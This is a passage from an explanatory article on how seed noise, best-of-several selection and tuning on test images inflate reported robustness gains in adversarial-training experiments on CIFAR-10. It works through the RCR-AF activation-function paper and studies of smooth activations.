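# Single-seed results and tuning on test data in robustness experiments: how far reported gains can be trusted

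## How a robustness gain is measured, and where chance and choice enter

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It is robust if it still gives the right answer when someone alters a picture slightly to make it fail. Ordinary networks do very badly at this, and since the late 2010s researchers have proposed many remedies, including new training methods, new activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions inside a network's units) and defences added to a finished model. The evidence for a remedy is usually a table in which it scores a few percentage points higher than its rivals on a standard set of test images.

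A gain of a few points may not come from the new method. The researchers may have trained only one network and been lucky. They may have tried forty settings of the new method but only one of the old, or chosen settings using the test images. All of this can happen in good faith, and simple arithmetic shows how much each practice can add to the reported gain.

### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

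An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier mislabel it. The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the standard example, a photograph of a panda that the network labels a gibbon after a change too faint for a human to notice.

Researchers set the limit on the attacker's changes to an image, written ε, by convention. Much of this literature uses CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, and the usual limit lets the attacker change all 3,072 values, each by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

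The standard defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on perturbed images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation, θ the network's weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner part finds, for each image, the permitted perturbation that makes the loss largest. The outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

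Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the permitted range. It computes in which direction each colour value would have to move to raise the loss, moves every value one fixed step α that way, pulls back whatever has left the range, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

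Π stands for the pulling back, and S for the set of permitted perturbations. The CIFAR-10 network was trained with seven attack steps of size 2. It correctly classified 87.3% of the unaltered test images (its clean accuracy) and 45.8% of them under a 20-step PGD attack (its robust accuracy under that attack). Seven attack steps plus the weight update make eight passes through the network for each batch of images, where ordinary training needs one. This extra computation helps explain why so many papers report a single run.

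### From a trained network to one percentage

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, define robust accuracy as the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation. No attack can try them all. If an attack fails on an image, the image may be safe or the attack may be weak, so a score from an attack is only an upper bound on the true figure. (Certified accuracy, which counts only images that come with a proof, is a lower bound.)

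*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks meant to tighten the upper bound and measure it the same way for every model. The four are two versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different loss functions, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and a random search that uses only the model's outputs. Each attack is run only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. If all four fail on 5,000 of the 10,000 test images, the robust accuracy is 50%. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten points in 13 cases, so two scores are comparable only if they come from the same attack.

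### One experiment, from seed to published number

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new activation function makes a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, more robust on CIFAR-10.

A training run's seed is a number that fixes its random choices: the initial weights, the order of the training images, and the random crops and flips applied to them. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied these one at a time and trained 100 networks for each. Clean accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights changed, 0.25 when only the data order changed, and 0.26 when everything changed at once. Changing everything at once adds little spread because training is so unstable that it amplifies any disturbance to about the same size. Changing one weight by the smallest amount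 the computer can represent produced nearly as much spread as all the other sources together.

Training runs with the same seed can still give different results. A graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of sums in parallel and rounds each one, so the total depends on the order of the sums, which can differ from run to run. Summers and Dinneen got a standard deviation of 0.22 points from the GPU software alone. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020), the spread across runs with identical seeds was about 74% of the spread across runs with different seeds. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) explains that software settings can make results repeatable on one type of GPU, but two different types will still produce different networks.

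These figures are for clean accuracy, but the seed spread (the standard deviation across runs that differ only in their seed) seems to be of similar size for robust accuracy. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports 0.06 to 0.07 points over three runs of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 0.18 for standard adversarial training and 0.13 for the new method, over five runs each. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reports 0.28 and 0.14 over five seeds under AutoAttack. The largest values, 0.2 to 0.7 over three seeds, come from *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), where the attacker changes only a few pixels. A standard deviation from three or five runs can easily be off by a third, so about 0.2 points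 is a fair but rough working figure for adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

The researcher's choices also affect the result. The researcher has to search for values of hyperparameters, such as the learning rate or the shape parameter of the activation. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) ran complete hyperparameter searches 20 times with the training seeds held fixed. Randomness in the search changed the final score about as much as randomness in the initial weights did.

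The choice of checkpoint, the saved copy of the model whose score goes into the table, can affect the result far more than anything described so far. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, a network with standard adversarial training scored 52.67% under a 100-step PGD attack at its best checkpoint and 44.86% at its last. If one paper reported the last checkpoint and another the best, the second would show a gain of almost eight points even if both used the same method.

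Finally, the researcher attacks the network and decides which run to report. The attack also draws random numbers, but they change the measured accuracy very little. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four trained models. For a CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 62.82%, the standard deviation was 0.016 points, or between one and two images out of 10,000. For the other three models it was between 0.000 and 0.018 points. This is roughly a tenth of the spread from retraining, so a researcher who repeats the attack on one network learns almost nothing about how a second network would score.

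### The sample of test images

The 10,000 test images are themselves a sample, and another 10,000 photographs of the same kind would give a slightly different score. If a model gets a share p of all such images right, its score on n of them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n test images is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and n = 10,000, this is 0.5 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be a point above or below the measured one. Some researchers attack only a subset of the images to save time, and with 1,000 images the standard error rises to 1.6 points. Bouthillier and colleagues checked this formula against resampled data in three classification tasks and found a reasonable match.

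A one-point difference between two models on CIFAR-10 can still be meaningful, because both models are tested on the same images. If they were tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points, so one point would be only 1.4 standard errors. But an image that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, so the standard error is smaller and depends only on the images where the models differ. Suppose that under attack the old model classifies 5,000 images correctly and the new one 5,100, with 550 classified correctly only by the new model and 450 only by the old. The difference is 100 images, or one point, and its standard error is about the square root of 550 + 450, or 32 images. One point is then about three standard errors.

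A paired comparison needs the image-by-image results, which papers rarely report. It can show that one trained network is better than another, but most papers make a broader claim. A claim about the activation function also covers the networks that other seeds would have produced. To test it, the researcher has to train more networks with different seeds, and smaller gains require more of them.

### The best of several runs

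Suppose the new activation function has no effect on robustness. The researcher trains with it five times, gets 49.8, 50.4, 49.9, 49.7 and 50.2% robust accuracy, and reports only the best result, 50.4%. The mean of the five runs is 50.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The researcher trains with the old activation function only once and gets 49.9%. The reported gain of half a point comes entirely from seed noise and from selecting the best run.

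If k runs are equally good, independent, and scatter in the usual bell shape, the expected value of the highest score is

$$\text{mean} + c_k \times \text{seed spread}$$

where c_k depends only on the number of runs. For the five invented scores it gives 50.0 + 1.16 × 0.3 = 50.35.

| Runs or settings tried (k) | c_k | Added by best-of-k, seed spread 0.2 | Added by best-of-k, seed spread 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
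| 3 | 0.85 | 0.17 points | 0.51 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.37 | 1.12 |
| 46 | 2.22 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The k runs can differ in more than their seed. Trying 20 values of a shape parameter that has no effect and keeping the best score is in practice the same as picking the luckiest of 20 seeds. If the parameter does have an effect, the best score reflects both a real improvement and some luck. Neighbouring checkpoints of one run resemble each other, so picking the best of 20 checkpoints leaves less room for luck than picking the best of 20 separate runs.

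The bonus from reporting the best try grows slowly with the number of tries. Going from 5 tries to 46 less than doubles it, and with a seed spread of 0.2 points, no plausible number of tries would give a method with no real effect a gain of two points. Unequal numbers of tries still distort a comparison. If both methods have the same seed spread and report their best of five, the bonuses cancel on average, but if the new method had 20 tries and the old one 3, the new one starts with an advantage of about one seed spread.

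*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* lists its individual runs, so the formula can be checked against real data. Standard adversarial training scored 52.80, 52.28, 52.74, 52.55 and 52.63% under 100-step PGD. The best run is 0.20 points above the mean, close to the expected value in the table. The five runs with the new method averaged 54.91%, a gain of 2.31 points, and the worst of them (54.73%) beat the best baseline run by almost two points, which is too large a gap to come from seed luck. The five runs repeat settings that were already chosen, so they do not show whether the two methods were tuned equally.

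The best-known search for lucky seeds is Picard's *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*. Picard trained a small nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 with each of 10,000 seeds, at 30 seconds a run. Clean accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, a gap of 1.82 points. Picard also fine-tuned three pretrained networks on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, with 50 seeds each. For 50 runs, c_k is about 2.25, so the expected best scores were 75.71, 75.33 and 77.08%; the actual best scores were 75.69, 75.35 and 77.09%.

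Few researchers scan 10,000 seeds on purpose, but Picard worried that the field does so without noticing. A researcher who repeatedly changes a model and keeps whichever version scores higher is choosing among seeds as well as ideas, and reviewers who prefer high scores then select again among thousands of submissions. Picard concluded that many published results are probably overstated, not that the methods fail to work.

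### Luck of the run and luck of the images

Luck can raise a score in two ways. The random seed may happen to produce a better network than usual, and that gain disappears when the network is retrained with a different seed. The score may also be high because of which 10,000 photographs are in the test set. Retraining doesn't remove that gain, because the new network is tested on the same photographs. It disappears only when the test uses new ones.

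The seed and the test images can also interact. A network trained with one seed may happen to get right a few hundred borderline images that a network trained with another seed gets wrong, without being better in general. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of game-playing agents, uses a statistical model with separate terms for this interaction, the seed, the test item and the evaluation noise. An advantage that comes from the interaction disappears when the network is retrained or tested on new images.

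In ordinary training, nearly all of the spread in test accuracy between seeds comes from the particular images in the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings and split the test images into two halves. The best quarter of networks on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points across networks, but Jordan estimated that the variance in accuracy on the whole population of such images was 20 times smaller, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. For networks trained to convergence, this is evidence against Picard's inference that some seeds are intrinsically better.

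As Jordan points out, this partly defends papers that report a single run. If every run yields a network of the same quality, one run represents its method fairly. But the network's score is still noisy, and picking the highest of several scores still selects for noise.

It is less clear how far the finding extends to robust accuracy. A spread of 0.2 points could arise even between networks of equal quality. If 1,600 of the 10,000 test images each had a 50% chance of being classified correctly under attack, independently for each network, the scores would vary by that much. But Jordan found exceptions where training was unstable or the test images were of a different kind from the training images, and for certified accuracy, a seed that does well on one set of test data can also do well on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports correlations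 of 96.3% and 45.5% between a seed's results on two sets of test data, compared with 3.1% in Jordan's work.

### Why the worst attack counts and the best seed does not

AutoAttack keeps the worst result over many attempts, and most careful evaluations do the same with PGD, restarting it from several random points. This is sound, even though it resembles best-of-k in reverse, because robust accuracy is a worst case by definition. An image counts only if no permitted perturbation fools the network. One successful perturbation therefore rules the image out, whichever random start led to it, and anyone can check that perturbation. More restarts can only lower the score towards the true value. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% robust accuracy with one start of a 40-step attack and 90.4% with 20 starts, and the lower number is the better estimate.

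No such definition justifies reporting the best seed. A paper that proposes a training method makes a claim about how well it will work for the next person who uses it. That person will train with a new seed and should expect the mean result. Running more seeds makes the average a better estimate of that mean, but it also tends to raise the maximum further above it.

Researchers who release one particular network for others to download may train twenty and choose the best, but they need to measure how good it is on images that played no part in the choice. When two methods are compared, the attack must also be equally strong against both. If it uses fewer restarts against one method, some images will count as correctly classified under attack even though a longer search would have caused an error.

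## A 2025 activation function: a sweep of single runs against the best of three

In *RCR-AF*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed a new activation function and reported that it raises the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 2.14 points over ReLU, the most common activation function. They ran many settings of their own function once each and compared the best result with the best of three runs for each rival. The paper gives enough detail to calculate how much of the gain could come from luck and selection, and to look for explanations for the rest.

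### The function and the experiment

ReLU passes positive inputs on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GELU and Swish are smooth curves of roughly the same shape that dip slightly below zero for small negative inputs. The new function, RCR-AF, is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(1+e^{-\alpha x}\right) + x, \qquad x \text{ first clipped to } [-\gamma/\alpha,\ \gamma/\alpha]$$

The parameter α controls how sharply the curve bends near zero. Clipping replaces any input beyond γ/α with γ/α, so no unit can output much more than that.

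Yu and colleagues (2025) justify the design with Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random labels. When it is low, a model's performance on the training data is a better guide to its performance on new data. With γ fixed, a larger α lowers the clipping limit, which lowers an upper bound on the complexity. The bound keeps falling as α grows, so researchers can't use it to choose the best α. In the authors' own tests, clean accuracy dropped once α exceeded 50, so they had to find a good value by trial.

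For the robustness test, they trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs (passes through the training data) and used a running average of the weights as the final model. They fixed γ at about 66.72, varied α between 5 and 50, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Activation function | Score reported | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RCR-AF, α = 36 | highest in a sweep with one run per α | 51.96% |
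| ReLU | best of three runs | 49.82% |
| GELU | best of three runs | 49.36% |
| Swish | best of three runs | 47.45% in the text, 49.36% in a figure caption |

The two figures for Swish can't both be right. The one in the caption is probably a copying error, because it is identical to GELU's, and the text also gives the gain over Swish as 4.51 points, which fits 47.45%.

### How many tries each function had

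The score of 51.96% is the highest in the whole sweep, and the researchers describe no validation set, so they seem to have used the same test images both to pick α = 36 and to measure how well it performed. If they had fixed α in advance, the comparison would have favoured the rivals, since each had three runs and the new function had one run per setting.

The paper doesn't state how many values of α the sweep contained. If they were evenly spaced whole numbers from 5 to 50, including 36, they must have gone up in steps of one, which gives 46 values. At the reported 28 hours per run, 46 runs would take 54 days on the single graphics card listed. That is slow but feasible, and the same computing time would be enough for a fairer design with several seeds per function.

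Suppose all 46 values are equally good, and no better than ReLU. By the best-of-k formula, the highest of 46 scores is on average 2.22 seed spreads above the mean, and the highest of three is 0.85 above it. If s is the seed spread, the sweep gives the new function an expected advantage of

$$(2.22 - 0.85)\,s \approx 1.4\,s$$

To produce a gap of 2.14 points, s would have to be about 1.6 points.

The formula assumes independent runs and bell-shaped scatter, and the calculation also assumes that the spread is the same for both functions. Treating all values of α as equally good gives the largest estimate of the gain from selection, because if some values are clearly worse, fewer runs have a realistic chance of producing the top score. Assuming equal spread could lead to an underestimate, since the new function would gain more from selection if its scores varied more than ReLU's.

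Yu and colleagues (2025) also mention preliminary tuning runs that they left out of the results. Even if these brought the total to 200 runs, the advantage would rise only to 1.9 seed spreads, and the seed spread would still have to be 1.1 points to produce a gap of 2.14 points.

### Published seed spreads

The RCR-AF paper gives no repeated runs at α = 36, so nobody has published the function's seed spread. The closest substitute comes from *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), whose training framework Yu and colleagues (2025) followed. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues trained ten networks with standard image crops and ten with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. The networks were a larger type, WRN-28-10. Robust accuracy was 54.44 ± 0.39% with crops and 57.50 ± 0.24% with CutMix.

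Cho, Lee and Kim (2025) give a more recent figure in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*. Their five ResNet-18 runs scored between 22.12 and 22.52% under a 20-step PGD attack, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. They used a version of CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) in which some classes have far fewer images than others, so the figure is only a loose guide to CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

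The largest spreads come from training with a single-step attack, which takes little compute but can suddenly fail and leave a network with almost no robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports AutoAttack results over three seeds with spreads from 0.37 to 0.89 points, excluding networks that had failed completely.

The last column of the table multiplies each spread by 1.37, the unrounded advantage of a best of 46 over a best of three.

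| Source | Runs | Seed spread (points) | Expected advantage from the sweep (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* | 3 | 0.06–0.07 | 0.1 |
| *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* | 5 | 0.13–0.18 | 0.2 |
| Cho and colleagues | 5 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* | 5 | 0.14–0.28 | 0.2–0.4 |
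| Rebuffi and colleagues | 10 | 0.24–0.39 | 0.3–0.5 |
| *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* | 3 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.3–1.0 |
| *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* | 3 | 0.37–0.89 | 0.5–1.2 |

None of these spreads is close to 1.6. With a spread of 0.39 points, the sweep would give the new function an average lead of 0.53 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.34. A lead of 2.14 points would be more than four standard deviations above that average. If the ±0.39 is a 95% confidence interval for the mean and not a standard deviation, the spread is about 0.55 points and the average lead is 0.75, which is still much too small to explain a lead of 2.14.

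The choice of test images is also unlikely to explain the gap, which is 214 images out of 10,000. Even if the two networks disagreed on 2,000 images, the standard error of the difference would be only about 45 images.

### The smaller gain in clean accuracy

Luck is a much better explanation of the paper's other headline result. With ordinary training, RCR-AF reached 96.50% clean accuracy at α = 43, compared with 95.98% for ReLU, 95.77% for GELU and 94.99% for Swish. For this result, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained three networks per setting and reported the best of the three, both for RCR-AF and for the functions it was compared with. But they also varied α from 5 to 100. If they tried every whole number, RCR-AF had 96 × 3 = 288 tries, compared with three for ReLU.

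| | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tries for RCR-AF, if every whole number was used | 46 | 288 |
| Tries for ReLU | 3 | 3 |
| Expected advantage from selection | 1.4 seed spreads | 2.0 seed spreads |
| Reported gain over ReLU | 2.14 points | 0.52 points |
| Seed spread that would produce this gain | 1.6 points | 0.26 points |

A spread of 0.26 points is ordinary for clean accuracy. Summers and Dinneen measured that spread in networks with about 90% accuracy, and Jordan measured 0.15 points in more thoroughly trained ones. Selection alone would then add 0.3 to 0.5 points.

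That is probably too high, because the values of α were not all equally good. Clean accuracy rose as α went from 5 to 20 and fell again above 50. If only the 31 values from 20 to 50 could plausibly have scored best, selection would add between 0.25 and 0.4 points, still at least half of the reported gain. The 1.51-point gap to Swish is too large for selection to explain.

### The same function under an older name

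If the gain in robust accuracy is real, it still isn't clear what produced it. Leave out the clipping and write x as (1/α) ln e^{αx}. The two logarithms then combine:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(1+e^{-\alpha x}\right)+\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln e^{\alpha x} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(1+e^{\alpha x}\right)$$

The right-hand side is softplus, a much older activation function, with α as its sharpness. The only new element in RCR-AF is the clipping.

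At α = 36 the curve is also very close to ReLU. The difference between softplus and ReLU is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(1+e^{-\alpha|x|}\right)$$

It is largest at x = 0, where it equals ln 2/36, or about 0.019. At a distance of 0.1 from zero it is below 0.001. Yu and colleagues (2025) list the retention of negative inputs among the advantages of their function, but at the winning setting the function maps −0.1 to 0.0007, so it retains very little.

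The clipping limit at α = 36 is 66.72/36, or about 1.85. Clipping makes no practical difference on the negative side, where softplus is already almost exactly zero, but it limits the output on the positive side. The winning function is therefore a ReLU with a slightly rounded corner and a cap at about 1.85.

The experiment can't separate the effects of the corner and the cap, because α changes both. The table shows how many inputs each feature would affect if the inputs to the activation function had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The normalisation layers in a ResNet-18 make this roughly true in parts of the network. An input counts as in the corner if the slope of the curve there is between 10% and 90% of its full value.

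| α | Corner extends to | Inputs in the corner | Cap | Inputs above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.44 | 34% | 13.3 | almost none |
| 36 | ±0.06 | 5% | 1.85 | 3% |
| 50 | ±0.04 | 4% | 1.33 | 9% |

At the winning setting, each feature affects only a few percent of the inputs, and either could be responsible for the gain. The paper doesn't include two controls that would help to settle which one is: softplus with α = 36 and no cap, and ReLU with a cap at 1.85.

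Earlier work gave good reasons to test a capped ReLU. *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (2017) proposed one as a defence in its own right. A small perturbation can grow through a network's layers, and a cap limits how far it can shift the output, whatever weights the network has learned. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) had already tried a ReLU capped at 6 in adversarial training on ImageNet. Clean accuracy stayed within a percentage point of ordinary ReLU's. Accuracy fell by a few percent under the one-step attack used in training but rose under some multi-step attacks. These results are too mixed to predict what a much tighter cap would do on CIFAR-10.

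A cap could also raise the measured score without making the network more robust. The slope is zero above the cap, so an attack that follows the slope gets no information from units in that range and may miss a perturbation that would have worked. AutoAttack reduces this risk because it includes a random search that doesn't use slopes.

### Were the rivals tuned?

Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for the best sharpness of their own function but left Swish and GELU at their defaults. Swish also has a sharpness parameter, α, in its general form x/(1 + e^{−αx}), and the comparison fixes α at 1. GELU is very close to the same formula with α = 1.7.

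Other evidence also suggests that the training settings did not suit the rival activation functions. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports 50.64% for a ResNet-18 with Swish, also trained on CIFAR-10 without extra images. That is 3.2 points above the 47.45% in the RCR-AF paper, even though the evaluation combined AutoAttack with one further attack, which can only lower the score. Against the older figure, RCR-AF's advantage over Swish shrinks from 4.51 points to 1.32. The two set-ups differ in batch size and probably in other details, so the older figure can't simply replace the baseline, but it shows that a ResNet-18 with default Swish can do considerably better.

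The framework that the RCR-AF paper followed also included a safeguard that the paper doesn't mention. Rebuffi and colleagues trained two networks for each setting, then used robust accuracy on a separate validation set of 1,024 images to choose a checkpoint from each run and to choose between the two networks. With so few images the choice is noisy, but a network that does well on them by chance gets no advantage on the test set. It isn't clear which checkpoint the RCR-AF scores come from. This could matter, because robust accuracy often declines late in training. If the scores come from the last checkpoint, part of the gain might reflect a slower decline rather than a higher peak.

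### A follow-up without the cap

In March 2026 three of the four authors published a second study, *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026), which supplies one of the missing controls. They describe the base function as a parameterised softplus, and their formulas no longer include clipping. They tested it alongside Swish with adjustable sharpness and a third, more complicated function derived from the same formula, running each once at every whole-number α from 1 to 50. The network and data set were the same as before, but the training method was DAJAT, a form of adversarial training with stronger image augmentation.

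| Activation function | Sharpness α | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | – | 51.37% |
| Swish, default | 1 | 48.08% |
| GELU | about 1.7, as a Swish | 51.69% |
| Swish, tuned | 14 | 54.79% |
| Softplus, tuned | 28 | 54.57% |

Softplus without a cap beat ReLU by 3.20 points, so a gain of this size doesn't require the cap. The cap may still have contributed to the 2025 result, which came from a different training method.

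Tuning raised Swish's score by 6.71 points, far more than the difference between any two of the tuned functions. The ranking therefore depends on which functions are tuned. Softplus scores 6.5 points higher than default Swish but 0.2 points lower than tuned Swish, and seed noise could easily produce a difference of 0.2 points.

This study also chose its settings from single runs and describes no validation set, but luck is an even less likely explanation for its gain. The best of 50 runs is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so for luck alone to explain a gain of 3.20 points over a single ReLU run, the standard deviation across seeds would have to be about 1.4 points. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, which introduced DAJAT, reports only 0.06 to 0.07 points over three runs, though without the weight averaging normally used with the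 method.

The sweeps also suggest that the noise was small. Yu and colleagues (2026) plotted robust accuracy against each function's maximum curvature, the largest value of its second derivative (α/4 for softplus, α/2 for Swish and α for the third function). Below a curvature of 15, the three curves nearly coincide. They come from separate training runs, so they could not agree this well if seeds shifted each score by a point or more. At a curvature of 7, the three functions scored 54.57, 54.79 and 54.49%, a standard deviation of 0.16 points, which is in line with the published seed spreads.

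All three functions scored highest at a curvature between 4 and 10. The 2025 winner, α = 36, has a curvature of 9, so the best curvature fell in the same range in two sweeps with different training methods. Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern for Swish with two other training methods, a larger network and CIFAR-100, again with single runs.

Their explanation for the pattern is less well supported. They argue that too little curvature makes the network nearly linear, while too much makes the loss change too abruptly as the weights change, which tends to accompany poor performance on new data. But they measured this abruptness in networks with ordinary training, not in the adversarially trained networks whose robustness they wanted to explain. Curvature also doesn't predict how the standard functions rank. ELU, another smooth function, has a curvature of 1.0, closer to the recommended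 range than GELU's 0.8, but it scored only 43.11%. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that low curvature limits the decline in robust accuracy late in training. Both findings could be true if low curvature slows the decline but also lowers the peak.

The 2025 paper appears to have no revised version and no replication by another group. Subtracting the 0.3 to 0.5 points that selection would plausibly add leaves a gain of about 1.6 to 1.8 points over ReLU for the 2025 training set-up. Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that a slightly rounded corner makes a ResNet-18 more robust than either ReLU or default Swish, but they give no reason to prefer RCR-AF to a Swish with well-chosen sharpness.

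## Smooth activation functions: one claim tested by several groups

In their work on RCR-AF, Yu and colleagues (2025) repeat an earlier claim that smooth activation functions make networks more robust than ReLU does. Several groups have tested this claim since 2020, with very different results. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in ordinary training settings, especially weight decay, which can change robust accuracy more than most new methods do.

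### Better gradients for the attack and for the weights

ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 where its input crosses zero. Adversarial training uses slopes both to find the perturbations and to update the weights. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) argued that this jump weakens the attacks used in training and makes the network learn less from them.

They tested this on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. To save computing time, they trained with a one-step attack that could change each colour value by up to 4 on a 0–255 scale. They measured robust accuracy with a 200-step PGD attack of the same size. In their most informative experiment, the network always computed its outputs with ReLU, but they replaced ReLU's slope with that of a softplus with α = 10 in some of the gradient calculations during training.

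| Where training used the softplus slope | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Finding the perturbations | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four networks use plain ReLU when they classify an image, so the gain of 3.9 points must come from training. Training the ReLU network with more computation did not match that gain. Using two attack steps instead of one raised its result by only 0.6 points, and doubling the number of epochs lowered it by 1.8.

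Xie and colleagues then replaced ReLU completely. Softplus with α = 10 reached 38.7% robust accuracy, ELU 41.1% and Swish (which they call SiLU) 42.3%, a gain of 9.3 points over ReLU. Clean accuracy hardly changed. ELU and Swish, unlike ReLU, give non-zero outputs for negative inputs, which might have explained their higher robust accuracy. To test this, the researchers designed SmoothReLU, which has no kink but is exactly zero for negative inputs, and it still reached 40.3%.

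They also made a smooth activation function, ELU, non-smooth. ELU has a parameter, and its slope jumps at zero unless that parameter equals 1. As they raised it from 1 to 2, robust accuracy fell steadily from 41.1% to 33.2%, about the same as ReLU's. CELU, a version of ELU that stays smooth at every setting, lost at most 0.5 points over the same range.

Xie and colleagues report one score per activation function and don't state how many seeds they used. They chose Swish for their larger networks using the same ImageNet validation images they report results on. This selection is unlikely to explain the gains, because even with a seed spread of one point, picking the best of six functions would add only about 1.3 points, and the weakest smooth function they name beat ReLU by 5.7 points. They trained all the functions with the same recipe, including a weight decay of 0.0001, so the comparison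 doesn't show whether ReLU would have done better with other settings.

### Mixed results on CIFAR-10

The same paper includes a short test on CIFAR-10, again using one-step training, but with a ResNet-18 and AutoAttack. Softplus beat ReLU by 2.3 points and GELU by 0.7, but Swish and ELU did significantly worse than ReLU. Their error on the training images was also 4.1% and 10.6% higher, so these networks had trouble even learning the task. Xie and colleagues suspected the training settings and left finding better ones to future work.

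Gowal, Qin and colleagues at DeepMind ran a larger test in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). They trained WRN-28-10 networks with a ten-step attack, both on CIFAR-10 alone and with 500,000 extra images, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack plus one further attack.

| Activation function | Smooth? | CIFAR-10 only | With extra images |
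|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | yes | 51.40% | 59.54% |
| Leaky ReLU | no | 51.00% | 58.55% |
| ReLU (ten runs) | no | 50.80 ± 0.23% | 58.41 ± 0.25% |
| GELU | yes | 50.66% | 59.37% |
| Softplus | yes | 50.61% | 57.83% |
| ELU | yes | 49.20% | 56.48% |

Swish ranked first both with and without extra images. The paper's text reports a gain of 1.13 points with them and 0.8 without them, but its table gives 0.60 instead of 0.8. The order of the other functions changed between the two settings, mainly because GELU moved from fourth place to second. Smoothness did not predict rank well. Softplus and ELU scored below ReLU in both settings, while Leaky ReLU, which is not smooth, scored slightly above it. Gowal and colleagues concluded that ReLU "remains a good choice".

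They selected networks more carefully than Xie and colleagues did. For each alternative function they trained two networks and chose between them on separate validation images, as Rebuffi and colleagues later did. ReLU's score is the average of ten runs. Choosing the best result from five alternatives with two runs each can add at most as much luck as choosing the best of ten runs, which adds 1.54 times the seed spread, or 0.35 to 0.39 points. Luck could therefore account for more than half of the 0.60-point gain, but only a third of the 1.13-point gain. They used the same training settings for every function, including a weight decay of 0.0005. That value was already common for ReLU networks, so the comparison may have favoured ReLU.

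### Weight decay as a hidden cause of gains

Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step:

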